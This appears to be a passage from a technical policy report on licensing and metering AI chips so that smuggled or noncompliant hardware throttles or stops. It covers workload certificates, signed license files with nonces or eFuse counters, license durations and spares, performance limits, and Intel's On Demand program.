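The owner first declares whether a job is training or running a model, and which parts of memory will hold the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), the training data and any data from users. Approved system software compares the declaration with the code and with what happens as the job runs. For example, chips regularly combine their updates to the weights during training, so a job that did this would look suspicious if the owner had declared it as running a model. If the software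 can't determine whether the declaration is accurate, it can sign a log of the evidence for the verifier to examine later.

The verifier can run its tests in a trusted execution environment without reading the owner's secrets. The owner approves in advance how much information comes out, which might be a single yes or no.

Genuine certificates are of limited use if the owner can delete the incriminating ones. One solution is for each chip to keep a count of its certificates in storage that only lets the count increase. If the chip reports 41 certificates and the owner has handed over 40, the verifier knows one is missing. The verifier sends a nonce with each request for the count, so the owner can't answer with an old count.

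Another solution is to add up the computing time. A thousand chips running continuously for 30 days provide 720,000 chip-hours. If the certificates account for only 600,000, the owner must explain the other 120,000. Idle time could explain the gap, but not if the owner has claimed that the chips were nearly always busy.

Baker and colleagues describe harder problems that nobody has fully solved. An owner could disguise a forbidden model's weights as the output of an innocent program, or add chips without the reporting software to a cluster and run the undeclared work on them. Chips could guard against the second trick by checking that neighboring chips also run the approved software. Recognizing disguised models and data remains an open research problem.

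Developers released a limited version of workload certificates as open-source software in 2023. Britain's AI Security Institute has used related hardware features in a pilot that ran confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. But Baker and colleagues expect a determined owner to be able to break the security features in current chips, so workload certificates are the least ready of the possible conditions for renewal.

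A verifier who doesn't trust the owner's chips can repeat some of the work itself. The owner hands over copies of the model saved at different points in training, and the verifier reruns a randomly chosen stretch between two of them and compares the results. An owner might cheat by submitting "training" code that replaces the weights with numbers calculated elsewhere, so the verifier must also check that the code trains the model. Power meters can help show whether the declared jobs account for all the electricity used, but these external measurements have a margin of error, so a small amount of forbidden work could go undetected.

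Even with complete records, a verifier might prove only that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, or scored below a certain level on a test for dangerous abilities. Whether models under that limit are safe is a political question, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that it is separate from what can be verified.

### Compliance-locking step by step

Workload certificates become a condition for renewal when the chip needs an answer to them. In the version that Baker and colleagues outline, the process would run as follows:

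1. The chip runs a job and signs a workload certificate for it.
2. The owner sends the certificate to the verifier, who checks the signature and whether the job was allowed.
3. If it was, the verifier signs a confirmation and returns it.
4. The chip checks the verifier's signature and continues at full performance for another period.
5. If no valid confirmation arrives in time, the chip throttles itself.

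The signed confirmation serves as an operating license, and the verifier that signs it acts as the authorizer. The chip only has to check the signature and track its allowance. The verifier applies the rule, so it can use tests that are too complicated to build into a chip and can change them later.

A hidden data center loses its performance unless it sends in certificates, which reveal its existence. If the agreement also required owners to declare all their data centers, sending them would not be enough to keep the hidden one running.

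Baker and colleagues say in one passage that the verifier confirms that the chip is in compliance, and in another that it confirms only that it has received the certificates. Confirming compliance stops forbidden work sooner, but the verifier has to reach a judgment before each deadline, and a mistake or a backlog can slow legitimate chips. If the verifier only has to confirm receipt, owners still have to hand over their records, but it can reply almost at once and then study them for as long as it likes.

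For most early schemes, receipt of the files looks like the better condition for renewal. An honest owner can always meet it by sending them, so a failure is much easier to interpret than a doubtful test result. But an owner can truthfully report a forbidden training run and keep it going until somebody reads the certificate and acts.

### Seeing every license without a veto

The verifier can also learn from license requests even if it cannot refuse them. In Baker and colleagues' arrangement for missing chips, the owner uses a few chips to approve requests, and the verifier watches those chips through a device on the network cable or by controlling physical access to them.

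This gives the verifier something like a census. Suppose a government has declared 200,000 AI chips, and over one license period the verifier sees requests from 230,000. The verifier then knows that at least 30,000 chips are undeclared, but not where they are or what they are being used for. An agreed count could be very useful to rivals who trust nothing else about each other.

The drawback is that the verifier can't stop a chip in response to what it learns. It has to protest, demand an inspection or threaten to leave the agreement, just as it would without a lock. But a mistake by the verifier can't stop a chip either, and the owner doesn't have to give a rival control over its computers. This arrangement seems best suited to states that want better evidence but would never accept a foreign veto.

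The census works only if nothing except the approving chips can sign licenses. If the government kept a copy of the private key in another building, it could license hidden chips without the verifier knowing. The census would also miss any chips whose lock the government had defeated, because they would need no licenses.

### When a flagged chip is probably innocent

A very accurate test can still flag more legitimate chips than diverted ones. Suppose smugglers have diverted 10,000 of one million licensed chips, or 1%. A location test catches 95% of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 9,500 diverted chips and 9,900 of the 990,000 legitimate ones, so slightly more than half of the flagged chips are legitimate.

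This happens because legitimate chips far outnumber diverted ones, and even a small error rate across 990,000 chips produces many errors. The test is still very useful to investigators. They can search 19,400 chips instead of a million, and nearly half of those will be diverted, compared with one in a hundred chosen at random. A wrongly flagged chip means only an unnecessary visit. If the same result shut chips down automatically, 9,900 legitimate chips would stop working, while 500 diverted chips that had passed the test would keep running.

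The proportion depends heavily on how common smuggling is. The table applies the same test to a million chips at three different rates.

| Share of chips diverted | Diverted chips flagged | Legitimate chips flagged | Chance that a flagged chip is diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 5% | 47,500 | 9,500 | 83% |

Nobody knows which row of the table is closest to the truth. Feldgoise told Tavenner that it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of chip smuggling is hidden. The true total would be twice what investigators have found if half is hidden, and ten times as much if 90% is. That fivefold difference is enough to move from the second row to the third. An authorizer could narrow the range by inspecting a random sample of chips, including some that had passed the test.

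Frequent renewals make false alarms more common. A chip with a six-day license must be renewed about 60 times a year. If each renewal had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 45% of legitimate chips would fail at least once a year. In practice, the errors would probably be concentrated in certain data centers, such as those with slow connections, which would fail repeatedly while others never did. Most owners would then avoid false alarms, but repeating the test wouldn't help much. An authorizer that doubts a slow reply will learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as a visit or a check from a server on another network.

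Whether to stop a flagged chip depends on the harm from each kind of mistake as well as on the odds. Let q be the chance that the chip is diverted, L the harm of letting a diverted chip run until the next check, and S the harm of stopping a legitimate one. Stopping it is better than letting it run if

q × L > (1 − q) × S

With the 1% rate, q is 49%, so stopping the chip makes sense only if L is at least about 4% larger than S. That is doubtful for a single chip, because one more processor adds little to a smuggler's supercomputer. The rent lost through wrong decisions is also modest. At $2 an hour, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100 in one calculation, stopping 9,900 chips for a week would lose about $3.3 million. Customers probably lose more, since stopping a few chips can interrupt a job running on thousands. The comparison also omits the option of renewing the license for a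 few days and sending someone to look, which will often be better than stopping the chip or renewing its license as usual.

Some failures are much clearer. If an inspector asks for a particular chip and the owner can't produce it after a fair chance to do so, refusing the next license harms no legitimate user at that site. Failing to hand over certificates that the chip has counted is similar. In both cases the owner can clear up a mistake by producing the missing item, whereas a company whose internet traffic takes a strange route may be unable to prove its innocence quickly. A designer who wants some failures to stop chips automatically should start with those an honest owner can correct, and allow time for outages and administrative errors.

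### Responding to ambiguous evidence

When the evidence falls short of this, each of the graded responses that Baker and colleagues propose can correspond to a different decision about the license. They wrote these responses for agreements between states, but most would also suit a domestic authorizer.

The mildest response is to ask for an explanation. Arms control treaties have often had permanent commissions where experts from both sides deal with misunderstandings before they turn into accusations. An authorizer could do the same with a help desk and a few engineers. It could renew the license for the normal term while it waited for an answer, since a single slow reply is poor grounds for a stronger response.

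If the explanation is unconvincing, the verifier can investigate that owner more closely than it could investigate everyone. It might inspect more chips, interview more employees or run new tests on the suspicious jobs. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly recounts all the nuclear material at a facility, which is slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues see the expense as useful because it gives owners a reason to keep their records in order. The authorizer could issue shorter licenses during the investigation so that it could act soon after the investigation ended.

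More intrusive checks come next. A test that normally returns only yes or no could return more detail, although each added detail might expose something about the owner's models or customers. People could also examine records that only programs had processed before. Baker and colleagues would begin with the owner's employees, some of whom may already have access through a whistleblower program, and let the verifier's staff read the code only later. At this stage, the authorizer could make renewal depend on the owner's cooperation.

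In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that some or all of the owner's data centers shut down while it investigates. Baker and colleagues treat this as an emergency measure because of the economic cost. Withholding licenses would force such a shutdown without anyone entering the building, but only after the current licenses expired. An authorizer that expects emergencies therefore has to keep licenses short from the start, even when it has no particular reason to distrust anyone.

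The remaining option is a partial penalty, or one that applies only with some probability. It is meant for an owner who commits many small violations, each with a plausible excuse, that together amount to a serious violation. If ambiguous evidence never had consequences, this would be a safe way to cheat. An authorizer could respond by licensing fewer of the owner's chips or allowing them less performance, depending on the kind of throttle the chips have. Some honest owners would also be penalized, so the penalty should be small enough for them to bear and easy to reverse when better evidence arrives.

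## Issuing a license and checking it on the chip

To renew a chip's permission, an authorizer has to issue a license file that only that chip will accept, once, for a limited amount of work. In Petrie's 2024 design, the file contains the chip's identity number, a license number, an allowance of clock cycles and a signature. It doesn't include an owner, location, purpose or date, so the chip can't check any of these. The authorizer has to check them before signing, because the chip will also accept a license signed by mistake.

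The identity number keeps an owner from running thousands of chips on one license. This works only if the owner can't change the number, since otherwise they could give every chip the same one. For chips without a suitable number, Petrie suggests generating a random one and storing it in protected memory, where the owner can read it to apply for licenses but can't change it.

The license number prevents a license from being used twice. The chip records the highest number it has used and accepts only a higher one. O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that rejects any number lower than the last one used. Followed literally, that rule would let the chip accept its latest license repeatedly.

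The chip also rejects an unreasonable allowance, such as a negative number. Since only the authorizer can sign licenses, this check mainly guards against the authorizer's own errors. A similar limit on the license number would be sensible, because if the authorizer typed 4,200 instead of 42, the chip would then reject every license from 43 to 4,200.

Some proposals add to these four parts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes an expiration date for the license, which the chip can enforce only if it has a trustworthy clock. Petrie and colleagues suggest licenses for particular actions, such as very large training runs. An authority would grant these licenses after auditing the developer.

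### Choosing a signature that will last

The signature is only as strong as the mathematics behind it. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the algorithms, but said that the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers, are unaffected. A scheme designed now should sign its licenses with one of those standards.

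Whether a weak signature method can be replaced later depends on where the chip stores the authorizer's public key. Petrie's 2024 design puts the key in the firmware, so a firmware update can replace both the key and the method. Intel's system for selling extra processor features writes a key to the processor's internal memory after manufacture (Box 2022, *Intel Software Defined Silicon*).

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes a new kind of chip with the public key built permanently into its circuits. The chip has thousands of small locks, each of which checks its own licenses. The permanent key prevents anyone from swapping in a false one, but it also prevents the manufacturer from replacing the key if a mathematical breakthrough defeats its signature method. Petrie therefore recommends using several signature methods on the same chip, including some that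 resist quantum computers. The firmware approach allows a replacement, but the manufacturer must sign the update with a method that the breakthrough hasn't broken.

### From request to expiry

Suppose a chip belonging to the company in Malaysia is running on license 41. If the authorizer approves the company's application for another license, it writes license 42 for that chip, sets the allowance and signs the file.

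Petrie would have the regulator sign licenses and the manufacturer distribute them from its existing servers. The regulator then doesn't have to run a large delivery service, and the manufacturer, which doesn't have the private key, can't approve a chip by accident. The manufacturer could still lose or delay a license, but the chip would reject an altered one.

The company loads license 42 into memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. When license 41 runs out, the firmware looks there for another license and checks all four of its parts. If license 42 passes, the chip records its number as used and then adds the allowance to its meter. The chip repeats these steps whenever it starts up.

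The chip has to record the number before the work begins. Otherwise, the company could cut the power shortly before the allowance ran out and then use license 42 again. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) tested this order on reconfigurable hardware that approved individual computing jobs. A gate between the processor and the accelerator, the circuit that did the computing, marked each approval as used before releasing the job. It released all 21,000 approved jobs and rejected all 2,100 attempts to repeat one. However, a job that fails partway needs a new approval. Similarly, a company would lose license 42 if its power failed just after the chip recorded the number.

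While the chip is computing, the meter counts down clock cycles, though it could count other things, such as calculations or energy. At zero, the chip halts and checks for license 43. If the license is missing, the chip displays an error message and won't resume computing until somebody supplies it.

Expiry does no permanent damage, which matters because some licenses will fail to arrive for innocent reasons. In an earlier design, a chip that failed a location check erased a key it needed to start up. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) expected about one honest check in a thousand to fail, so in *5G CATS* they replaced the erasure with short "execution leases". The chip halts when its lease lapses and resumes after the next successful check.

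### A permanent record or a fresh nonce

A record of used licenses helps only if the owner can't rewrite it. Ordinary flash memory isn't enough on its own, because an owner could copy its contents before using a license and restore them afterwards. Having the chip sign the record doesn't prevent this, because the old record also has a valid signature.

Petrie's solution is to use eFuses, tiny links that a chip can burn but never repair. Chips already use them to stop a return to older firmware. If the chip burns one for each license, the owner can't turn the count back. But Petrie guesses that existing chips have only tens or hundreds of unused fuses. With 100 fuses and a working life of five years, each license must last at least

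(5 × 365 days) / 100 ≈ 18 days

A new chip could avoid this limit. Petrie's 2025 paper estimates that 2,000 one-time memory bits would be enough for daily licenses over five years.

Alternatively, the chip can generate a fresh nonce for each request. The owner passes it to the authorizer, which signs a license for that nonce. The chip accepts a license only if its nonce matches the current one, so an old license will not work. After accepting a license, the chip can delete the nonce, so it needs no permanent record of used licenses.

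This method depends on good random numbers. Petrie's 2025 design uses 128-bit nonces, which allow about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different values. The paper considers a million chips with 1,000 locks each, using two licenses per lock per day for five years. It gives a total of 36 trillion licenses and a 10⁻²⁵ chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one. The correct total is 3.65 trillion, which makes the chance about 10⁻²⁶. Both probabilities are too small for an owner to gain anything by waiting for a match.

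An owner who could interfere with the random number generator might not have to wait long for a nonce that matches an old license. If interference left only a million possible values and the owner had kept a year of daily licenses, about one new nonce in 2,700 would match. An owner who could restart the chip once a minute would then get a match in about two days on average. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness so that an attacker would have to control all of them.

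A nonce also doesn't identify the chip that produced it. The owner of a smuggled chip could submit that chip's nonce under the identity number of a chip the authorizer trusts, and a license containing only the nonce would then work on the smuggled chip. The license therefore needs to include an identity number for the chip to check, unless the chip signs its request with its own private key.

| | Record of used licenses | Fresh random nonce |
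|---|---|---|
| Protected permanent memory | Needed to count every license used | Not needed to prevent reuse |
| Random numbers | Not needed | Must be unpredictable |
| Messages from the chip | Identity number, which stays the same | A new nonce for every request |
| Licenses in advance | Owner can store several | Owner can't store any for use after a restart |

A designer can combine the two by making the nonce from the chip's identity number and a permanent count of licenses. Petrie includes this as an option for locks without a random number generator. This again requires permanent memory, and an attacker might be able to cut off the high voltage needed to write to it. If the count then stopped rising, the chip would repeat its nonce and accept the same license again.

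### What happens when the power goes off

In both of Petrie's designs, a chip loses the rest of its current allowance when it is turned off. A restart at a random moment in a one-week license wastes three and a half days of permission on average. A chip with stored licenses can start the next one immediately, but a chip that uses random nonces has to send a request and wait. After a power cut at a data center with 10,000 chips, all of them would need new licenses before the center could work normally again, and if a storm caused the power cut, it might also have brought down the internet connection.

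Equipment failures alone would use up few licenses. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a training job on about 32,000 of Meta's chips. At that rate, an average server would have about four interruptions in five years. Even if every interruption cut the power, each chip would lose only about four of its 100 licenses.

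Planned shutdowns could use up more licenses. If the operator turns every chip off once a month for maintenance, an 18-day license runs out partway through the month and the shutdown cuts the next one short. Each chip then uses two licenses a month, so 100 licenses last only 50 months instead of the planned 60. Month-long licenses would use only about 60 fuses over five years, but they would also take longer to run out after the authorizer withdrew permission.

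A chip with protected, rewritable memory could save its remaining allowance instead. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the meter's reading once an hour, because constant writing is slow and wears out flash memory. A capacitor, which stores a small electric charge, would provide enough power to save the latest reading when the electricity failed. But an owner who disabled the capacitor could repeatedly run the chip for 59 minutes, cut the power and restart from the old reading, so that those minutes were never counted. O'Gara and colleagues also mention rounding up recorded use at each start. Adding at least an hour would make this trick pointless, though honest owners would lose a little of their allowance each time they restarted.

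Losing the allowance helps enforcement considerably against theft. A thief normally has to unplug a chip to take it away. If the chip uses random nonces, it then can't work again without a new license, even if its old one had weeks left. The thief may also get any spare licenses stored for the chip, so an authorizer worried about theft should issue few of them. Losing the allowance doesn't help against a smuggler who is the registered owner, who can keep applying for licenses as if the chip had never moved.

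### Supplying a disconnected data center

With a permanent record, an employee of an isolated data center carries out a list of identity numbers once, and after that carries signed files in on a drive. No further information has to leave the building, which suits operators who isolate their chips to protect secrets. However, if the authorizer asks for proof that the chips have used their earlier licenses, the employee must also carry signed reports out.

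With nonces, staff have to collect the chips' requests, take them to a connected computer and bring back the answers. They can do this before the current licenses run out, but after a power cut the chips stay idle until the answers arrive.

The operator may also worry that someone could hide stolen information in the outgoing files. Petrie estimates that a chip with many locks would send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces for each renewal, or about 100 megabytes for 10,000 chips. If the nonces are random, an inspector couldn't easily spot stolen information among them, because encrypted data looks just like random numbers. Nonces made from a count avoid this problem, because the inspector can work out in advance what each one should be.

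Stored licenses with a permanent count therefore seem better for an isolated site. Nonces suit a well-connected data center, especially if its existing chips have few spare fuses.

### How long each license should last

Because the allowance is a number of cycles, the time it lasts depends on the chip's speed. At an assumed 1.7 billion cycles a second, the allowance in Petrie's sample license lasts

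10¹⁵ / (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

A chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up the allowance about a day sooner. An authorizer that wants every license to last a week has to set a different allowance for each chip model, and a chip that runs below its usual speed will still take longer to use it up.

Spare licenses keep a chip running when renewals stop arriving, even if the authorizer has refused permission, because the chip can't distinguish a refusal from a broken cable. If its owner has a current one-week license and two one-week spares, the chip can run for up to three weeks after the authorizer stops approving renewals. But the spares guarantee an honest owner only two weeks of operation during an outage, because the outage may begin just as the current license is about to expire.

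More generally, suppose each license lasts L days and the authorizer keeps the owner supplied with n spare licenses. An honest owner can keep running for at least nL days in an outage, while an owner who has lost permission can continue for up to (n + 1)L days. The table compares several choices for chips that run continuously for five years.

| License length | Spares | Guaranteed cover in an outage | Longest use after approval stops | Licenses used in five years |
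|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2 | 2 days | 3 days | 1,825 |
| 1 day | 14 | 14 days | 15 days | 1,825 |
| 7 days | 2 | 14 days | 21 days | 261 |
| 18.25 days | 0 | None | 18 days | 100 |
| 18.25 days | 1 | 18 days | 37 days | 100 |

Fourteen daily spare licenses cover a two-week outage as well as two weekly ones do, but they let a chip run for at most 15 days after approval stops, rather than 21. Short licenses with several spares are therefore better than long ones with few, provided the chip can count enough of them. A chip with only 100 fuses can't, so its authorizer has to accept either having no cover in an outage or waiting more than five weeks for a refusal to take full effect.

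An authorizer can keep the reserve small if it has a backup way to deliver licenses. Petrie's 2025 paper suggests making licenses last for days and planning for satellite links or couriers when the usual connection fails. If a courier can reach every data center within three days, a two-week reserve mostly helps owners who have lost permission. Remote sites might need a larger reserve, and the authorizer could set a different one for each owner.

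An authorizer could make the delay very short with Rajaraman and colleagues' leases. Their chip contains a 5G radio and receives a new lease after every successful location check, so a refusal could take effect almost at once. They leave the exact length of a lease to policymakers. But the chip also stops if somebody cuts the radio link, and it couldn't work in a data center without an outside connection.

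### Limiting stockpiles

An owner who expects to lose permission has a good reason to request licenses early and save them. The authorizer can't cancel these licenses, because the chip checks them without needing to contact anyone. Six months of weekly licenses would keep a chip running for six months, even if the authorizer withdrew permission in the meantime.

Petrie's remedy is for the authorizer to ask for attestation before issuing more licenses. The chip signs a report of the highest license number it has used, and the authorizer compares that number with the highest it has issued. If the authorizer has issued license 44 and the chip is on 42, the owner has two spare licenses. The authorizer can refuse to send license 45 until the chip has started 43. This limits the stockpile without relying on the owner's word, as long as the owner can't extract the chip's private key and forge reports.

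With random nonces, an owner can't save license files for a later restart. But each lock in Petrie's 2025 design adds a new license's allowance to whatever it already has, so an owner could build up months of permission on a chip that stays on. The authorizer therefore has to limit how often it approves requests for each chip.

Expiration dates would limit both kinds of stockpile if chips also stopped using old allowances after that date. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a clock that keeps real time, so that chips could reject licenses after a set day. The clock would have to run without outside power and resist attempts to slow it down, which might involve changing its temperature or power supply. Honest owners' reserves would expire too, so there would still be a tradeoff between withdrawing permission quickly and keeping chips running during an outage.

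### Renewing licenses for 10,000 chips

A data center with 10,000 chips and one-week licenses needs about 1,430 renewals a day, or 520,000 a year. If an official spent one minute on each, each day's renewals would take about 24 hours. The owner should therefore submit one application listing all the chips, and the official should make one decision on it. Software can then sign and deliver the separate licenses, stopping only for chips that inspectors have reported missing or tests have flagged.

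Signing should not be a serious obstacle with one license per chip, since an ordinary server can produce thousands of signatures a second. Chips with many independent locks need far more signatures. With Petrie's figures of 1,000 locks per chip and two licenses per lock per day, 10,000 chips would need 20 million signatures a day, and a million chips would need two billion, or about 23,000 a second.

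Small errors are a bigger problem because large training jobs connect thousands of chips. In the usual arrangement, all of them have to work at the same time. If each chip had an independent chance of one in 10,000 of missing its weekly renewal, the chance that at least one of 10,000 would miss it is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Without spares, one missing file could stop the whole job. With two spares, the operator has at least two weeks to notice and correct the error. Spreading the expiry dates evenly over the week would smooth the authorizer's workload but wouldn't protect the job in a long outage, because once the first chip had used up its last spare, another would stop about every minute.

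Operators already have ways to limit the disruption from a failed chip. Salpekar and colleagues divide a training job into groups so that the other groups can continue while one recovers. They found that, on about 100,000 chips, this reduced the delay after a failure from ten minutes to three. The same method would help when a chip stopped for lack of a license, as long as the operator had a replacement chip with its own valid license.

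## Measuring use and limiting performance

A designer also has to choose what a license's allowance measures and what the chip does when the allowance runs out. Petrie's 2024 design counts clock cycles and stops the chip completely once it has used the allowed number. With other meters, some kinds of work would use up the allowance faster than others. A milder limit would leave the chip running slowly.

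### What a meter can count

A meter could count hours, energy, arithmetic operations, or data moving through the chip's memory or between chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that modern AI chips already track many of these. They also adapt a table from Kulp's RAND group that matches each quantity to the work that uses it. Much of that work is matrix multiplication, which multiplies large grids of numbers and makes up most of the arithmetic in AI. The version below adds a column for the gaps in each measure, which follow from how chips work.

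| What the meter counts | Work it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a movable decimal point) | High-accuracy matrix multiplication | AI work done with whole numbers |
| Integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers) | High-speed matrix multiplication | AI work done in floating point |
| Data moved to and from memory | Reading weights, intermediate results and training data | Heavy arithmetic on data the chip has already read |
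| Data moved between chips | Training or running a model on several chips | Any job that fits on one chip |
| Data moved between the chip and its host computer | Saving copies of a model, loading training data, training on several chips | Long jobs that need little new data |
| Energy | How heavily the chip is used | Differences in efficiency between chips |
| Clock cycles | How heavily the chip is used | Whether the chip was working or waiting |

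A meter that counted only floating-point operations would encourage owners to switch to integer operations. Counting several quantities closes such gaps. O'Gara and colleagues add that counting several would make tampering harder and let regulators adjust if AI development came to depend on different resources.

Petrie gives four reasons for counting only clock cycles. Clock cycles are the closest substitute for time in use, which is simple to write into a regulation. All AI chips can count them. A chip probably has several clocks, so it could compare them to detect tampering. The design only needs to turn chips on or off, so it doesn't need finer measurements.

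O'Gara and colleagues also call cycles an effective proxy for the number of operations used in training, but they are better at setting an upper limit. Suppose a chip can do 500,000 operations per cycle, roughly the peak for an H100 with the 16-bit numbers common in training. A license for 10¹⁵ cycles then covers at most 5 × 10²⁰ operations. Executive Order 14110, a US order that is no longer in force, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A training run of that size would need at least

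10²⁶ / (5 × 10²⁰) = 200,000 licenses

At peak speed, the training run would use 200,000 licenses, or 20 for each of 10,000 chips, and take about 116 days at two billion cycles a second. But arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data. If they averaged 40% of peak speed, the run would take 500,000 licenses and 290 days. An authorizer that had issued only 100,000 licenses could therefore be confident that the owner hadn't finished such a run on those chips, as long as it had based the calculation on the fastest number format they support. If it had issued 500,000, it couldn't tell whether the owner had trained one large model or many small ones, or had left the chips idle.

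Measuring energy would be fairer to an owner whose chips often wait, since a waiting chip uses less power. An inspector could also compare the chips' readings with the building's electricity meter. But a newer chip does more work with the same energy, so the authorizer would have to set a different allowance for each model, as it would with cycles.

### Full shutdown or reduced speed

Stopping the chip completely is the strongest response to an expired license and the simplest to define. But if an honest owner's license is late, a training job could stop before the owner has saved the latest results. A slower mode would give the owner time to save them and perhaps keep a small service running. O'Gara and colleagues describe throttles that reduce or remove either one capability or all of them.

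Suppose that 10,000 unlicensed chips can run at only 10% of their peak arithmetic speed. At best, they offer

10,000 × 10% = 1,000

unrestricted chips' worth of arithmetic. The 116-day training run would now take more than three years. That would probably ruin a company's plan to compete at the frontier, since newer chips would be available long before it finished.

A percentage limit is less effective against a larger stock of chips. At 10% speed, the 450,000 chips in the smuggling estimate that Tavenner cites could still do as much arithmetic as 45,000 unrestricted chips. If one organization could connect them all, it could do the same run in about 26 days at peak speed. Limiting them to the equivalent of 1,000 chips would mean running them at about 0.2% speed, which is close to a shutdown. In practice, smuggled chips are spread among many buyers, but a designer should still base the limit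 on how many chips one violator might gather.

The designer also has to specify what the 10% is a percentage of. If a chip normally trains at 40% of its peak, a limit of 10% of peak could leave it with as much as a quarter of its usual speed, because the slowed arithmetic units would spend less time waiting for data from memory, which would still run at full speed. The 10,000 chips could then do as much training as 2,500 ordinary chips, despite having the peak arithmetic of only 1,000. Pausing the whole chip for nine-tenths of each second would largely avoid this.

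A short period at reduced speed before the chip stops completely may be a good compromise. A day at 10% speed gives an honest owner time to save work and find the missing license, while limiting a violator to the equivalent of 2.4 hours of normal use.

Whatever the limit, it should barely affect licensed chips. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) want their device to have little effect on the speed of connections between chips. They suggest, as a rough guide, that AI developers would find a cost increase of 1–2% a significant burden in ordinary cases, rising to 5% if regulations required the device and 20% if senior leaders supported it.

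### Which part of the chip to slow down

Slowing one part of a chip affects only the work that depends on that part. Limiting arithmetic speed slows training severely but may not affect someone running a language model for personal use.

Suppose a model has 60 billion weights of one byte each. It runs on a chip that, roughly like an H100, can read 3,000 gigabytes a second from memory and do 10¹⁵ operations a second. To write one token, which is a word or part of a word, the chip reads all 60 gigabytes and does about two operations per weight. The reading takes 20 milliseconds and the arithmetic only 0.12 milliseconds, so with one user the chip writes about 50 tokens a second.

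At 10% of the chip's arithmetic speed, the arithmetic would take 1.2 milliseconds. The chip can do the arithmetic while it reads data, so the user would notice no difference. At 10% of its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it reads data, the chip would write only five tokens a second.

An arithmetic limit would affect a cloud company more, because its chips generate tokens for many users each time they read the weights. With arithmetic limited to 10%, a chip could generate about 830 tokens a second in total, enough for 16 users at full speed. Adding more users would slow the service for everyone. The limit would therefore restrict large services but not a thief running a stolen model for a few people.

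Limiting communication between chips targets large jobs more narrowly. Suppose each step of a training job takes 10 seconds of computing, and then the chips spend 2.4 seconds exchanging updates to the model. At 10% of the normal communication speed, the exchange takes 24 seconds and the whole step takes 34 seconds instead of 12.4, so training runs at about 36% of its usual speed.

The owner could recover the lost time by exchanging updates only once every ten steps, though the model might learn less well. O'Gara and colleagues report that AI developers are interested in training across several separate clusters, which also means working with slower connections. The researchers expect such training to weaken limits on the number of connected chips more than it weakens licensing. But a license that controlled only communication speed would have the same weakness as those limits.

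Owners also use these chips for work such as weather simulation and gene sequencing. Many scientific simulations need high-precision arithmetic, but AI mostly uses low precision. A limit on low-precision matrix multiplication would therefore spare much scientific work. An owner could still train a model on the high-precision units, but more slowly. A memory limit would be much worse for science, because many simulations do little arithmetic on each number they read.

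| Limit on an unlicensed chip | Training on many chips | Running a language model for one user | Non-AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Arithmetic at 10% | Up to 10 times slower | No noticeable change in the example | Slower if it relies on the restricted units |
| Memory bandwidth at 10% | Slower, but often by less than 10 times | 10 times slower | Many simulations almost 10 times slower |
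| Communication between chips at 10% | 2.7 times slower in the example, or less if updates are rarer | No change if the model fits on one chip | No change for jobs on one chip |

A scheme meant to stop smugglers from using chips at all needs a full shutdown or something close to it. If the rule covers only large training runs, limiting arithmetic and communication together would do less harm to other users, but unlicensed owners could still run existing models on a small scale.

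### Intel On Demand

Through its On Demand program, Intel sold licenses for optional features of its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors. These included circuits that speed up encryption, compression and database searches. Intel offered customers a one-time purchase or a pay-per-use arrangement through companies such as Lenovo and HPE.

Customers could have a feature activated at the factory or buy it later. For later purchases, Lenovo's *Using Intel on Demand* (2024) gives these steps:

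1. Lenovo emails the customer an authorization code.
2. The customer enters the code on Lenovo's website, along with the server's model and serial number and the processor's own inventory number.
3. The website generates an activation key for that processor. The customer downloads it and installs it through the server's management software.
4. The customer turns the server off and on again to activate the feature.
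5. The customer can then send Lenovo a report of the processor's current configuration.

The processor itself checks the license. According to the Linux kernel documentation (2022), it authenticates the activation file with a previously installed certificate before changing its configuration.

Much of the licensing system described in Intel (2022) resembles an operating license. The license file contains its own identity number and the processor's inventory number. For metered licenses, the processor counts how long each feature is in use, normally in seconds, and separately counts the total time it has been on. It can also sign a report on its licenses and meter readings, using an elliptic-curve method rather than a post-quantum one.

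An operating license's meter counts down until the chip halts. A one-time license has no allowance to run out, and the pay-per-use counters only record consumption. On Demand was also not built for frequent renewal. Its processors issue warnings when the memory that holds licenses reaches 50%, 75% and 90% of its update limit. A customer who buys two features might never see a warning, but weekly renewals could eventually wear out the memory.

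Lenovo also let customers move a license from a defective processor to its replacement by entering both inventory numbers. An authorizer for AI chips would need a similar service, since large data centers regularly replace broken hardware. But an owner could report a working chip as broken to get a license for another one. Short licenses limit the benefit of lying, because the old chip soon stops working unless the authorizer renews its license too.

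Intel appears to have ended On Demand. It archived the program's public software repository on November 10, 2025, according to TechSpot. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel also removed most of the program's documents from its website, and infers that the company has abandoned it. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that the program is also missing from Intel's newer Xeon 6 processors.

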